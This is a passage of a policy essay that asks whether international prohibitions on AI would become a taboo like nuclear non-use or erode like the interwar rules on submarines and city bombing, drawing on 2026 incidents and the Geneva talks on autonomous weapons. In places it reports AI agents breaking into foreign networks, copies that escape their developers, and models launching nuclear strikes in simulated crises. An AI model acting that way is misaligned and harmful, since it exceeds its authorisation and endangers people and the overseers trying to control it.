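Australia had good reasons for this. The United States is its closest military ally, officials rated the breach as low in impact, and OpenAI admitted its part. Australia can also regulate OpenAI's Australian business much more easily than it can change American law. It is not unusual for governments to avoid blaming one another for accidents. After Chernobyl, no state brought a legal claim against the Soviet Union, although the fallout had forced farmers in several countries to restrict food sales.

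Such restraint keeps accidents from becoming diplomatic crises, but it does not establish that a state must answer for its companies' systems. If victims always take their complaints to the company, a behaviour line between states will have no consequences for states. The US government would have little reason to expect to be held responsible the next time an American AI agent broke into a foreign network.

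Rivals might be less patient. In the interview about Shenzhen, Bessent called Chinese AI models "dangerous" and said they were being used in cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times. In the words reported, he identified the models by country rather than by company. Chinese officials could easily do the same with an American model. The Medicare case is therefore a better guide to how allies will handle lines on what AI systems do than to how the United States and China would.

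### An attack disguised as a malfunction

A state can exploit the difference between the two kinds of line by ordering an attack and blaming the software. If an accident leads to a demand for an explanation and a deliberate attack leads to sanctions, the attacker will want the other side to believe the attack was an accident.

States already disguise cyberattacks. In 2017, the NotPetya program displayed a ransom demand, as criminal software does, but victims who paid could not recover their files. Governments also deny attacks. According to the White House, Biden complained at the Lima meeting of Chinese cyberattacks on civilian infrastructure. According to China's foreign ministry, Xi replied that no evidence supported the charge. An AI malfunction would give an accused government a more plausible excuse, because real malfunctions of this kind have happened.

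A victim could look for a pattern in the targets. If faulty agents chose targets at random, and one in ten of the networks they might reach were militarily valuable, three independent faults would all hit valuable networks only one time in a thousand. But a faulty agent's targets are not random, because they can depend on its task. The agent in the Medicare case was researching spending on medicines and went to health agencies, so one working on a defence contract might well go to military ones.

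The accused state could make its explanation more believable by shutting the system down, returning any stolen files, paying for the damage and letting a neutral expert examine the records. A state that had ordered the attack would be reluctant to do this because it would lose most of what it gained. Records may be incomplete or false, though. As with arms inspections, an honest state could also look guilty because it refused to show its records for fear of exposing other secrets.

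The opposite mistake, treating an accident as an attack, could be more dangerous. The Straits Times reported that if an AI system had interfered with nuclear command, leaders might have only minutes to decide. Jiang also described a case with no attacker, in which one country's defensive AI responds automatically to suspicious activity and the other country mistakes the response for an attack and retaliates.

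Jiang proposed a military hotline for such incidents, so that one side could tell the other that an operation was unauthorised or still under investigation. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University doubts the value of the existing military crisis line. Chinese officials declined American calls about the balloon that crossed the United States in February 2023. She thinks nobody on the Chinese side wants to talk until the top leaders have decided on a response, which can take days. For the hotline to work, a duty officer would need permission in advance to say "this was not ordered, and we are checking", even before anyone had told the president.

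## The argument that AI prohibitions could become like the nuclear taboo

A prohibition can last with few inspectors and no agreed punishment if leaders come to believe that breaking it is wrong. Some scholars think this happened with nuclear weapons. If AI prohibitions could develop the same way, it would matter less that most of them are hard to check.

### How people came to see the bomb as different

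In *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, Tannenwald (2005) describes the nuclear taboo as a prohibition on using nuclear weapons first that exists in practice, though the nuclear powers accept no law against first use. The taboo is the belief that first use is wrong. The long record of non-use is evidence that people hold this belief, but it could have other causes.

Few people in August 1945 believed that using nuclear weapons was unacceptable. About 86 per cent of Americans surveyed shortly after the war approved of the atomic bombings. The firebombing of Tokyo that March had killed 80,000 to 100,000 people, slightly more than died at once in Hiroshima, and most American leaders saw the atomic bomb as a continuation of the same campaign.

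Officials could have classed the atomic bomb with ordinary explosives or with poison gas. The US War Department played down reports of radiation sickness, apparently because it feared the comparison with gas. President Truman was more troubled, and the day after the attack on Nagasaki he ordered a halt to further atomic bombings. In 1946 he gave custody of the weapons to a civilian commission instead of the armed forces. In 1948 a UN commission placed them in a new category, weapons of mass destruction, alongside lethal chemical and biological weapons and any future weapon of comparable effect.

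Mass protest came later. In 1950 about 500 million people signed a communist-led peace council's petition to ban the bomb, which suited Soviet policy. After the American hydrogen bomb test of 1954, fear of radioactive fallout brought scientists, churches, students and housewives into a movement across North America, Western Europe and Japan. By the mid-1950s American polls were beginning to show majorities against using nuclear weapons first.

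The Eisenhower administration fought this change. "Somehow or other we must manage to remove the taboo", Secretary of State John Foster Dulles told colleagues in October 1953. The government adopted a policy of treating small nuclear weapons like any other munitions, and Dulles argued in public that they need not cause vast destruction. By 1957 he had conceded that world opinion was not ready to accept their use. He feared that if the United States used nuclear weapons in a local war, people would see it as a ruthless military power, as they had seen Germany. According to Tannenwald, neither he nor Eisenhower personally shared the taboo, and they held back partly because they believed other people did.

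From 1961, the non-aligned countries voted in the UN General Assembly for a ban on using nuclear weapons. The nuclear powers refused but accepted narrower limits, such as a nuclear-free zone in Latin America and, in 1978, assurances to countries without nuclear weapons. Each crisis that passed without nuclear use also strengthened the habit of not using them.

Tannenwald thinks the nuclear taboo arose partly through luck. If Eisenhower had been president before Truman, she writes, it might have developed quite differently or not at all. She also credits the slow spread of nuclear weapons, which gave the taboo time to become established.

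### Taboo, tradition or fear of retaliation

Political scientist T. V. Paul describes a weaker restraint he calls a tradition of non-use. According to The Strategist's *Hiroshima, Nagasaki and seventy years of nuclear non-use*, he traces it to the weapons' terrible effects and the damage their use would do to a state's reputation. On this account, a government that expected little damage to its reputation would have much less reason to hold back. Stanford's Scott Sagan also prefers the word "tradition", because he thinks leaders were mostly being prudent and worried about setting a precedent.

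Tannenwald replies that leaders talked about a taboo and felt an obligation, and that a taboo can survive a violation that would end a tradition. For example, revelations of child abuse in the Catholic Church did not weaken the prohibition on child abuse. But Dulles's complaints fit Paul's account as well as they fit Tannenwald's, because Dulles was worried about his country's reputation.

Many strategists think deterrence is the main reason nuclear weapons have not been used since 1945. Fear of retaliation explains the restraint between Washington and Moscow well, but it is a weaker explanation for restraint in the American war in Vietnam or the Soviet war in Afghanistan, where the enemy had no nuclear weapons. Even in those wars, a nuclear-armed ally of the enemy might have stepped in, and nuclear weapons were not much use against guerrillas.

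The length of the record does not settle the matter either, because a fairly dangerous world could have produced it. If the chance of nuclear use had been 1 per cent every year, the chance of 81 years without it would be 0.99^81, or about 44 per cent. At 2 per cent a year, it would be about 19 per cent. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) adds that the taboo may look robust because of survivorship bias, since people can study only the crises that ended without nuclear use. This bias applies mainly to all-out war, because historians would have survived a limited nuclear attack, such as a few bombs dropped in Korea, and could have studied it.

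### What survey experiments show

Surveys can test whether people today hold the belief that Tannenwald describes. In *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans to imagine that al-Qaeda was building a nuclear weapon in a laboratory in Syria. Respondents chose between a conventional and a nuclear strike on the laboratory, and the researchers varied how likely the conventional strike was to succeed.

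*Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (Sagan and Valentino, 2017) then recreated Truman's choice in a survey. The survey used a representative sample in July 2015, according to Stanford News (2017). Respondents read a news story in which Iran had attacked an American warship and Congress had declared war. The president could send troops to march on Tehran, which would kill 20,000 Americans, or drop a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city to try to end the war. In another version, diplomacy could end the war if Ayatollah Khamenei stayed on as spiritual leader.

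| Scenario | What Americans answered |
|---|---|
| Syria: both strikes have a 90 per cent chance of success | About a fifth preferred the nuclear strike |
| Syria: nuclear 90 per cent, conventional 45 per cent | About half preferred the nuclear strike |
| Iran: bomb kills 100,000 civilians | Just over 59 per cent would approve of the decision |
| Iran: bomb kills 2 million civilians | About 59 per cent would approve, and almost half preferred it |
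| Iran: bomb kills 100,000, or Khamenei stays as spiritual leader | Over 40 per cent chose the bomb |

The Iran figures come from The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives*, Washington Monthly's *Nuclear Testing* and War on the Rocks' *How Americans Feel About Going to (Nuclear) War*. Approval hardly changed when the number of civilians killed was 20 times higher. The Khamenei result is perhaps the most damaging to the idea of a taboo, because respondents could end the war without the bomb. *How Americans Feel About Going to (Nuclear) War* interprets that result as a sign that respondents wanted vengeance.

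Press, Sagan and Valentino concluded that Americans have only a weak aversion to nuclear weapons and care mainly about whether they work. Most people showed some aversion, preferring a conventional strike when it worked equally well. But many favored a nuclear strike once it offered a clear advantage, whereas a taboo is supposed to hold even then.

Janina Dill later worked with Sagan and Valentino on surveys that found similar attitudes in Britain, France and Israel. But when Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery reran the Iran experiment with added questions about law and ethics, they found that norms against targeting civilians did restrain people. Their result supports the rule that armies must spare civilians more directly than it supports a taboo on nuclear weapons. Using a nuclear weapon that kills few civilians could break the taboo without breaking that rule.

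*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports further online experiments run since 2019 with the Iran scenario. It finds that people have no general approach to nuclear weapons, and that their answers depend on context, political identity, gender and how punitive they are. It warns against assuming that leaders will avoid nuclear use in a deep crisis.

These respondents all read a short story in peacetime, and none had to give the order. The surveys also test only part of Tannenwald's claim, because Eisenhower and Dulles worried about opinion abroad as well as at home. A Cold War document quoted in Schwartz (2024) predicted that Americans would probably rally behind a nuclear war against the Soviet Union, while proportionately more people in Western Europe would doubt that it was just.

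### The strain since 2022

Russia has repeatedly threatened to use nuclear weapons since it invaded Ukraine in 2022. Vieluf (2025), in *Nuclear norms under pressure*, sees a "normalisation of escalation" that includes these threats, attacks on nuclear power plants and Russia's withdrawal of its ratification of the test ban treaty. Larkin and Goddard (2025), in *Five Questions on the Logic of Nuclear Nonuse*, argue that precise new weapons and the decline of arms control have created new risks. People who object to nuclear weapons because of mass killing might accept a strike on a remote bunker with a small, accurate one, but people who object to any nuclear use would not.

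The Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation's *Nuclear Complacency Report 2025* (2025) is based on a one-day meeting of researchers, journalists and religious leaders. It describes the voices of Hiroshima's survivors as receding and people as passively accepting a new arms race. This is only an impression, but the youngest people who remember 1945 are now in their eighties.

Carpenter disagrees in *Why the Nuclear Taboo Is Stronger Than Ever* (2025). In her favour, Russia has fought a long and costly war against a country without nuclear weapons and has not used its own. Its leaders may have feared the Western response or anger in China and India, or doubted that a bomb would help. The war has so far shown that the prohibition can survive open threats, but not which of these reasons mattered.

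### How an AI taboo might form

Proponents of an AI taboo argue that dread of uncontrolled AI is already widespread, and that scientists, campaigners and smaller states could turn it into stigma, as they did with nuclear weapons. Leaders who expected condemnation would then hold back, even from acts that inspectors would struggle to detect. The European Leadership Network's *From nuclear stability to AI safety* makes a related case for using the atomic age's methods of building norms for AI.

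Polls only partly support the claim about dread. A Pew survey of 25 countries, published in October 2025, found that a median of 34 per cent of adults were more concerned than excited about AI, while 16 per cent were more excited than concerned. In the United States, half were more concerned. The Future of Life Institute, which organised that month's open letter against superintelligence, polled Americans at the same time and found that nearly two-thirds thought superhuman AI should never be built, or not until it could be shown to be safe. These surveys predate the incidents of 2026, so concern may be higher now.

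The Chinese public seems more favourable to AI. In an Ipsos survey reported in Stanford's AI Index for 2025, 83 per cent of Chinese respondents thought AI products did more good than harm, compared with 39 per cent of Americans. Ipsos's Chinese sample is more urban and educated than the country as a whole, but the gap is large. A taboo between the two leading AI powers would need both publics, or at least both governments, to dislike the same thing.

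Concern in a poll is also much weaker than a taboo, as the nuclear experiments suggest. In similar experiments on autonomous weapons, reported in Michael Horowitz's *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (2016), Americans became significantly more willing to develop the weapons when they read that other countries or armed groups were developing them. Support for limits on AI training would probably fall in the same way if the poll question mentioned that China was ahead. The eight-to-one preference for human control over faster AI development would be better evidence of a taboo if it persisted when the question included that information.

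The claim about scientists and smaller states has more support. Researchers who had built the first atomic bombs founded what became the Federation of American Scientists in November 1945, three months after Hiroshima. In March 2026 the Federation published its own lessons for AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks*. AI researchers have also organised early, and the leaders behind the Call for Control come mostly from countries that do not build the most capable models.

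Maas (2019), in *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence?*, draws three lessons from nuclear history, two of which are that building a norm into institutions can slow the spread of a weapon and that organised communities of experts can help start arms control. In the 1960s, for example, a group of American specialists argued that missile defences would fuel the arms race, and won over their own government and then Soviet officials. The meetings between Chinese and Western AI scientists could play a similar role if either government listened.

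Maas also warns that many military uses of AI will stay prone to "normal accidents", failures that complex systems produce even when everyone follows the rules. He concludes that assurances of "meaningful human control" are largely inadequate. A taboo can make a general ashamed to hand a decision to a machine, but it cannot stop the machine from malfunctioning, so a taboo would help enforce red lines on what states do much more than red lines on what AI systems do.

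Governments may also resist a stigma against AI, as they resisted the one against nuclear weapons in the 1950s. American and other Western officials put peace groups under surveillance and suppressed information about radiation. The Soviet Union promoted the stigma to discredit a weapon in which it lagged, and China could promote a stigma against the most advanced AI for the same reason. China's motive would make Americans suspicious, but the nuclear stigma spread even though American officials dismissed Soviet proposals as propaganda.

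The claim that stigma works without verification is the weakest of the three. The whole world would know at once if a state used a nuclear weapon in war, even without inspectors, so non-use is poor evidence about prohibitions that states can break in secret. Biological weapons are a better test, and the Soviet Union kept a huge secret programme while condemning such weapons in public. If a leader fears condemnation but does not himself believe the act is wrong, the taboo restrains him only when he expects others to find out.

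Stigma could make insiders more likely to report breaches of an AI prohibition. An engineer who thinks a project is monstrous is more likely to report it than one who thinks it breaks a technical rule. Because detecting most AI breaches currently depends on insiders reporting them, this may be the most practical benefit of an AI taboo.

### Horror, usefulness and the memory of Hiroshima

Critics object that using a nuclear weapon is a single act whose horror is immediate and visible, whereas the public would see nothing comparable in most breaches of an AI red line. People would also need to connect a later disaster with the breach that made it possible.

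The history gives a partial answer, because campaigners had to work to create much of the horror at nuclear weapons. Most Americans approved of the bomb when they first learned of it. Campaigners later publicised its invisible fallout, which made people think of it as a poison as well as an explosive. AI campaigners could do the same with invisible dangers, but they would need a harm that reaches ordinary households, as radioactive milk did. The 2026 break-ins were too remote from most people's lives to have that effect.

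The usefulness of AI is a harder problem for the analogy. The nuclear taboo let the great powers keep the main benefit of their weapons, deterrence, because they could hold thousands of warheads without firing them. CNAS's *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) contrasts nuclear and chemical weapons to show how the desire for arms control varies. States gave up gas altogether, although nuclear weapons are far more destructive. AI companies earn money by running their models, so a taboo on the technology itself would take away the benefit along with the danger. A narrower taboo on AI launching missiles would leave that benefit in place.

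Stigma can limit a useful technology if it attaches to only one of its uses. In February 1997 scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep. Within a year the Council of Europe had opened for signature a protocol banning human cloning, before anyone had cloned a human being. When the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had edited the genes of twin girls as embryos, researchers around the world condemned him and a Chinese court sent him to prison for three years. Cloning and gene editing continued for other purposes in medicine and farming.

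Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Several of them contrast the lack of consensus on AI risks with the consensus that followed Hiroshima, but they overstate the consensus of 1945. The bombing shocked governments into considering radical ideas such as the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for an international body to control dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The opening that the bombing created for an agreement lasted only a few years, while the taboo took about fifteen years to form.

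Even so, campaigners against nuclear weapons could point to Hiroshima, its survivors and photographs. Without these, people might have found it much harder to imagine what they were opposing. Advocates of AI prohibitions reply that some technologies, including blinding lasers, were banned before they were used. Scher and colleagues make this argument for their draft treaty, which forbids states even to seek superintelligence. They contrast their treaty with the 1968 non-proliferation treaty, which was meant to contain a weapon that already existed. These precedents show that states can agree on a ban before a disaster. But most of these bans, like the one on cloning, required states to give up little, so they are weak evidence that a ban on something as valuable as superintelligence would last.

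The taboo also developed alongside deterrence, so nobody can tell how it would have developed alone. Tannenwald replies that the nuclear stalemate between the superpowers became important only in the 1960s, after a tentative taboo had appeared. That is probably right about the stalemate, but fear of a wider war with the Soviet Union was already restraining the United States in Korea. Some AI strategists want to create an equivalent of deterrence for AI. Hatz describes a proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which each power would deter the other from seeking dominance by threatening to attack its critical AI infrastructure. The threat would work only if each side could see what the other was building, and a mistaken attack could start the war it was meant to prevent.

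The nuclear taboo is a single case, and Hatz notes that other scholars have warned against reading too much into it. For AI, the most plausible route may be to extend that taboo before trying to create a new one. In *AI Arms and Influence*, AI models in simulated nuclear crises showed little sign of the taboo. GPT-5.2 tried to limit its nuclear strikes to military targets but still launched them. Companies have since replaced these models, and simulations cannot predict what a newer system would do in a real crisis. But campaigners for the ban on AI launch decisions can still use the results to make the simple argument that a machine may not share the human horror of nuclear war.

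## The argument that AI prohibitions would erode like earlier declared lines

The rival forecast is that states would declare AI prohibitions, keep them while it was easy to do so, and abandon them under pressure. The rules on submarine warfare and city bombing failed this way early in the Second World War, and governments have weakened their norms on cyberattacks more gradually since 2015. In each case, governments had publicly accepted the limits before breaking them.

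### Submarines and armed merchant ships

Britain, the United States, France, Italy and Japan were among the powers that signed a protocol on submarine warfare in London on 6 November 1936. Papers Past's *Protocol Signed* reproduces the rule from a newspaper of the time. No warship could sink a merchant ship before putting its passengers, crew and papers in a place of safety, unless the ship persistently refused to stop or actively resisted a search. Germany joined within three weeks and the Soviet Union the following February. The UK government's *Procès-Verbal relating to the Rules of Submarine Warfare* gives these dates and lists 46 states, which was most of the independent states of the time.

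The protocol even survived an early challenge. In 1937, during the Spanish Civil War, Italian submarines secretly attacked merchant ships in the Mediterranean. Britain and France met other governments at Nyon in Switzerland and cited the protocol. They then sent destroyers with orders to sink any submarine that broke it, and the attacks nearly stopped.

A larger war exposed a flaw in the rule. To obey it, a submarine had to surface, stop the ship and look after a crew it had no room for. On the surface, it was so fragile that one gun on a merchant ship could sink it. Britain had planned since 1938 to arm its merchant ships, and when war began it also told them to report submarines by radio. The protocol did not specify whether carrying a gun or sending a report counted as active resistance.

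| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 3 September 1939 | A German submarine sinks the Athenia, an unarmed British liner |
| 21 September | Germany orders attacks on all ships, including neutral ones, sailing without lights at night in the English Channel |
| 1 October | Britain announces that it has ordered merchant ships to ram submarines |
| 17 October | Germany orders attacks without warning on all enemy merchant ships |
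| 24 November | Germany warns neutral ships that they are no longer safe around Britain and the French coast |
| 6 January 1940 | Germany orders unrestricted attacks on all ships in part of the North Sea |
| 18 January | Germany permits attacks without warning near enemy coasts wherever it can pretend that mines were responsible |

The rule lasted 44 days for enemy merchant ships and less than five months for most neutral ones. The sinking of the Athenia may have been a mistake. Erich Raeder, head of the German navy, claimed that an inexperienced commander had mistaken the liner for an armed merchant cruiser, according to TracesOfWar's *Verdict Erich Raeder*. Germany denied responsibility and later accused Winston Churchill of sinking the ship himself. The British Admiralty had already concluded that unrestricted submarine warfare had begun.

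Karl Dönitz, who commanded Germany's submarines, insisted at his Nuremberg trial that his navy had always stayed within the law, and testified that its rules at the start of the war came almost word for word from the protocol. The International Military Tribunal did not convict him for attacking armed British ships, but it found that sinking neutral ships in declared zones broke the protocol. It did not base his sentence on these breaches, partly because Britain had ordered its forces in May 1940 to sink all vessels at night in the Skagerrak, the strait between Denmark and Norway, and the United States had fought an unrestricted submarine war against Japan.

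The American decision to wage unrestricted submarine warfare had little to do with German conduct. *Targeting Enemy Merchant Shipping*, a work on naval law, cites the historian Talbott, who argues that the US Navy had chosen this policy before the attack on Pearl Harbor. He thinks the important decision was to build long-range submarines, because technology then drove policy.

### City bombing, error and reprisal

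On the day Germany invaded Poland, President Roosevelt asked the warring powers not to bomb civilians in undefended cities. Britain, France and Germany agreed, on condition that their enemies did the same. Germany bombed Warsaw heavily that month and justified it by saying the city was defended. In the west, both air forces mostly avoided cities until the following spring.

Errors then made restraint harder. On 10 May 1940 lost German aircraft bombed the German city of Freiburg, killing 57 people. The German government blamed the Allies. Four days later German bombers attacked Rotterdam while its commander was negotiating a surrender. A German general tried to call them off with flares, but many crews did not see the signal, and about 850 people died. The next day the British cabinet allowed its bombers to attack targets east of the Rhine.

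On the night of 24 August, German crews bombed central London, apparently after missing their targets. The British bombed Berlin the following night. Hitler promised revenge, and on 7 September his air force began mass raids on London. Historians disagree about how much the first error mattered, since German air commanders already wanted to attack London, and Britain had built a bomber force to strike Germany. *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation* (1994), an earlier article by Legro, treats both the submarine and bombing cases as inadvertent escalation. An error is more dangerous when a military service has prepared for the forbidden act and wants permission to begin.

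Britain also learned during the war that bombers were bad at hitting anything smaller than a city. A 1941 study of photographs found that only about a third of the crews who claimed to have attacked their target had come within five miles of it. In February 1942, when its leaders had few other ways to hurt Germany directly, Britain made the morale of German civilians the main object of its bombing.

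### Cyber norms since 2015

In 2015 experts from 20 countries, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed on 11 voluntary norms for states' behaviour online in peacetime. One was that states should not knowingly damage another country's critical infrastructure by cyberattack. The UN General Assembly endorsed the experts' report on 23 December. The same day, hackers whom Western governments later linked to Russian military intelligence cut the power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Russia denied involvement, and the norm led to no agreed punishment.

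In June 2021, after a criminal group shut down a major American fuel pipeline, President Biden tried a more specific line. He gave Vladimir Putin a list of 16 sectors, including energy, water and food, that Russia should treat as off limits. The list covered much of the economy. Weeks later, a Russian-speaking group called REvil attacked up to 1,500 businesses through a software supplier. Biden called Putin and threatened to act, and in January 2022 Russia arrested 14 alleged members of the group. But in September 2021 another gang had attacked a grain cooperative in Iowa and argued with it about whether it was large enough to count as critical.

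Cooperation ended when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. About an hour before the invasion, a cyberattack disabled satellite modems across Europe and cut off remote monitoring of 5,800 German wind turbines. Western governments blamed Russia.

Attackers can also prepare without causing damage. In February 2024 American agencies warned that Chinese state hackers, known as Volt Typhoon, had entered communications, energy, transport and water networks to be able to disrupt them in a crisis. The hackers had kept access to some networks for at least five years. China denied the accusation. In 2019 American officials told reporters that the United States had placed code in Russia's power grid.

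The 2015 norm forbids damage but does not clearly forbid access, so a state can preposition itself in another's networks and remain technically compliant while a few commands away from violating the norm. Even so, no state has openly used a cyberattack to cause mass deaths in peacetime. Fear of retaliation, doubts about whether such attacks would work, or the norm itself may explain that.

### Autonomous weapons in Geneva

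The closest AI case is the attempt to limit weapons that, once activated, choose and attack targets without human approval. Governments began discussing them in 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose 128 parties decide by consensus. The parties have not banned a new kind of weapon since blinding lasers in 1995.

In October 2026, 163 states, a large majority, backed a UN resolution calling for treaty negotiations, according to a Red Cross statement in Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). An expert group had prepared a list of elements for an agreement, but American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours in September editing the text, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень*. Their changes removed a requirement for a person to check targets identified by AI before a strike.

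Russia blocked the agenda when the review conference opened on 16 November. Halfway through the week, 98 states supported binding rules (Stop Killer Robots, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how little this majority could achieve. By Thursday evening, every operative part of the proposal was in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark disputed wording. On Friday the proposed "protocol" became a "framework protocol", and later an instrument with both binding and non-binding elements. At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, delegates considered a text to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the text no longer included prohibitions.

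Løvold, who works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, blames both Russia and the United States. Diplomats quoted by the Guardian accused Russia of acting in bad faith but thought the American delegates were looking for a compromise, according to the Romanian report *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici* from Antena 3. Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also preferred a non-binding agreement, while China expressed support for a new protocol or willingness to accept one. The American delegation cited Trump's talks with Xi about human control but would not commit to a treaty.

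The experts now have two years to develop a text and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, stressed that a binding treaty was still possible. But either Russia or the United States can veto it.

Autonomous weapons spread while governments were still discussing them. UN investigators reported in 2021 that drones used in Libya in 2020 had been programmed to attack without a data link to their operators, but did not establish that a drone had chosen its own victim. RBC-Ukraine reports that operators in Ukraine increasingly assign a task to a group of drones instead of piloting each one, although manufacturers expect people to keep deciding whether to strike. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) warned that such systems could become entrenched in military practice before any law existed. Anews' *Why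 is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) adds that public information does not always show how involved people were in an attack.

The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons show that states can have more to give up as negotiations go on. A ban in 2014 would mostly have restricted plans, but a ban now would take weapons and training methods away from armies that are using them. Because states never agreed to a ban, the talks don't show how an AI prohibition erodes after agreement.

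### How each test line could fail

An accident that others take for an attack most threatens the fourth test line, on autonomous attacks against infrastructure. Suppose a serious accident happens in a given month with probability a, and the victim treats it as deliberate and abandons the line with probability m. The chance that the line survives n months is

(1 − am)^n

If a is 5 per cent and m is one half, the line has a 74 per cent chance of surviving one year and a 40 per cent chance of surviving three. If better communication reduced m to one tenth, the chance of surviving three years would rise to 83 per cent. The numbers are invented, and governments can recover from one misunderstanding, but the example shows why a working incident channel could matter more than a stricter rule. In 1939 and 1940 governments lied about their errors, which made honest explanations less believable.

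The line on help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons is more vulnerable to exceptions. Governments will want AI to help design vaccines and protective equipment, and defensive research on a disease often requires knowing how to make it worse. If each government decides for itself which work is defensive, the exception could cover most of what the line was meant to forbid, just as the exception for "active resistance" came to cover almost every British merchant ship. An exception limited to named laboratories that other states know about would be harder to expand.

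Unpunished breaches could weaken the ban on self-copying. The first escaped copy will probably do little harm, and its developer will shut it down and apologise. Governments would consider sanctions disproportionate, just as Australia found no reason to confront Washington over the Medicare portal. After ten such incidents, a government that wanted to punish the eleventh would have to explain why it had tolerated the others.

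The limit on training and self-improvement is the prohibition most exposed to the risk that states later discover how much they would gain by breaking it. A government might accept a cap while it thinks larger models bring only modest gains, then find that one more training run would produce a model able to break an enemy's codes or repair its own economy. The American navy's plans changed similarly once it had submarines that could cross the Pacific.

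The nuclear launch line avoids most of these problems, but it could still weaken at the margins, because states could put more AI into the systems that inform a launch decision without breaking it. The Pentagon's strategy for linking its command systems uses AI to organise and analyse incoming information, and Fujimoto and Benz note that one of the strategy's five lines of effort is to bring nuclear command and communications into the same system.

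### Testing the argument

The erosion argument has four premises:

1. A declaratory line lasts only while each side expects the other to keep it.
2. Accidents and disputed cases will weaken that expectation.
3. Other states will leave most breaches unpunished, because punishment is costly and each breach looks small.
4. As the technology improves, the forbidden act will become more useful to at least one side.

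If all four are true, one side eventually stops complying and the other follows.

The first premise fits the submarine and bombing rules, where restraint put a state at a disadvantage if its enemy showed none. It fits the nuclear launch line poorly, because a state that automates its launch decisions mainly endangers itself and gives its rivals little reason to copy it.

The incidents of 2026 provide plenty of evidence for the second premise. But most past misunderstandings that destroyed a line happened during a war, when each side already expected the worst. Australia and OpenAI resolved their misunderstanding by email and in parliament. An AI line between the United States and China would operate in conditions somewhere between these two cases, and a crisis over Taiwan would quickly bring those conditions closer to war.

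The third premise is too strong. At Nyon, Britain and France stopped secret breaches by threatening to sink the submarines responsible, without naming Italy. Russia's arrests in 2022 suggest that pressure on a government can sometimes reach the private groups on its territory. (Syria's chemical weapons are a contested case, since Obama did not use force after the 2013 gas attack, but his threat of force helped make Syria surrender most of its declared stock.) These successes required a state willing to act and able to identify a target. With AI, victims may not know who caused a breach or whom to threaten.

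Whether the fourth premise holds depends on the prohibition. Better technology makes a large training run more valuable, but it does not obviously make an escaped AI system more valuable to anyone.

Defenders of AI prohibitions can fairly reply that earlier lines eroded when nobody verified compliance. The 1936 protocol, Roosevelt's appeal and the cyber norms all lacked inspectors, while the treaties on intermediate-range missiles and strategic launchers had them and restrained both superpowers for decades. Part of this difference arises because governments accept inspectors mainly for limits they already want. Inspections also would not have saved the 1936 protocol's submarine rule, because everyone could already see the breaches. Where verification isn't feasible, Fujimoto and Benz suggest confidence-building measures, in which rivals share information about military AI without accepting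 limits on it.

A norm can still partly restrain states that break it. When Germany allowed its submarines to sink ships where it could blame mines, its wish to avoid open responsibility confined those attacks to places where the excuse was plausible. Russia denied attacking Ukraine's grid, and to stay hidden, hackers must usually avoid the most destructive acts. For many weapons, fewer or more covert breaches mean fewer deaths. But a hidden training run may be as dangerous as an open one, and perhaps more so if secrecy keeps outside experts from checking the system.

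After a prohibition fails, states can still write it into law. Armies used gas in the First World War, and states banned its use again in 1925. After the bombing of cities in the Second World War, governments added protections for civilians in the 1949 Geneva Conventions, and a 1977 protocol explicitly banned area bombing. States that wanted to ban cluster munitions moved negotiations out of a forum that required consensus and adopted their own treaty in 2008. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons may now do the same, though probably without Russia or the United States.

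This pattern offers little reassurance about AI prohibitions meant to prevent irreversible harm, because a rule can come long after the harm. The rule against area bombing came 37 years after the Blitz began.

### Evidence that would favour the erosion forecast

A few years without a known breach would be weak evidence of whether a taboo is forming or the line is eroding. Suppose the two forecasts start out equally likely, and the chance of a year without a known breach is 95 per cent if a taboo is forming and 85 per cent if the line is eroding. Three such years would raise the probability that a taboo is forming only from 50 to about 58 per cent. A government that openly gave up a useful system to respect the line would be much stronger evidence. If that were four times as likely when a taboo is forming as when the line is eroding, one case would raise the probability from 50 to 80 per cent.

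A government's response to being caught in a breach could also distinguish between the forecasts. A denial fits both, because Germany denied sinking the Athenia even as it abandoned the rule. Punishing those responsible and accepting tighter controls favours a taboo, while arguing that a rival broke the line first, or that the rule never covered this kind of case, favours erosion.

Reactions to repeated incidents also help show whether a prohibition is eroding or becoming a taboo. The erosion forecast implies a milder response to the fifth AI break-in than to the first, and the taboo forecast implies a harsher one. The number of reported incidents is less useful because better detection also raises it.

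The prediction that AI prohibitions will erode would gain support if the Geneva text due by 2028 dropped its prohibitions while more armies let drones choose their targets. A binding text with prohibitions that both Russia and the United States accepted would be strong evidence against it, because both countries would be giving up weapons they already value. The loose understanding between the United States and China on military decisions offers a similar test. If the next version replaces "involved" with "informed", the limit will have weakened without anyone announcing a breach.
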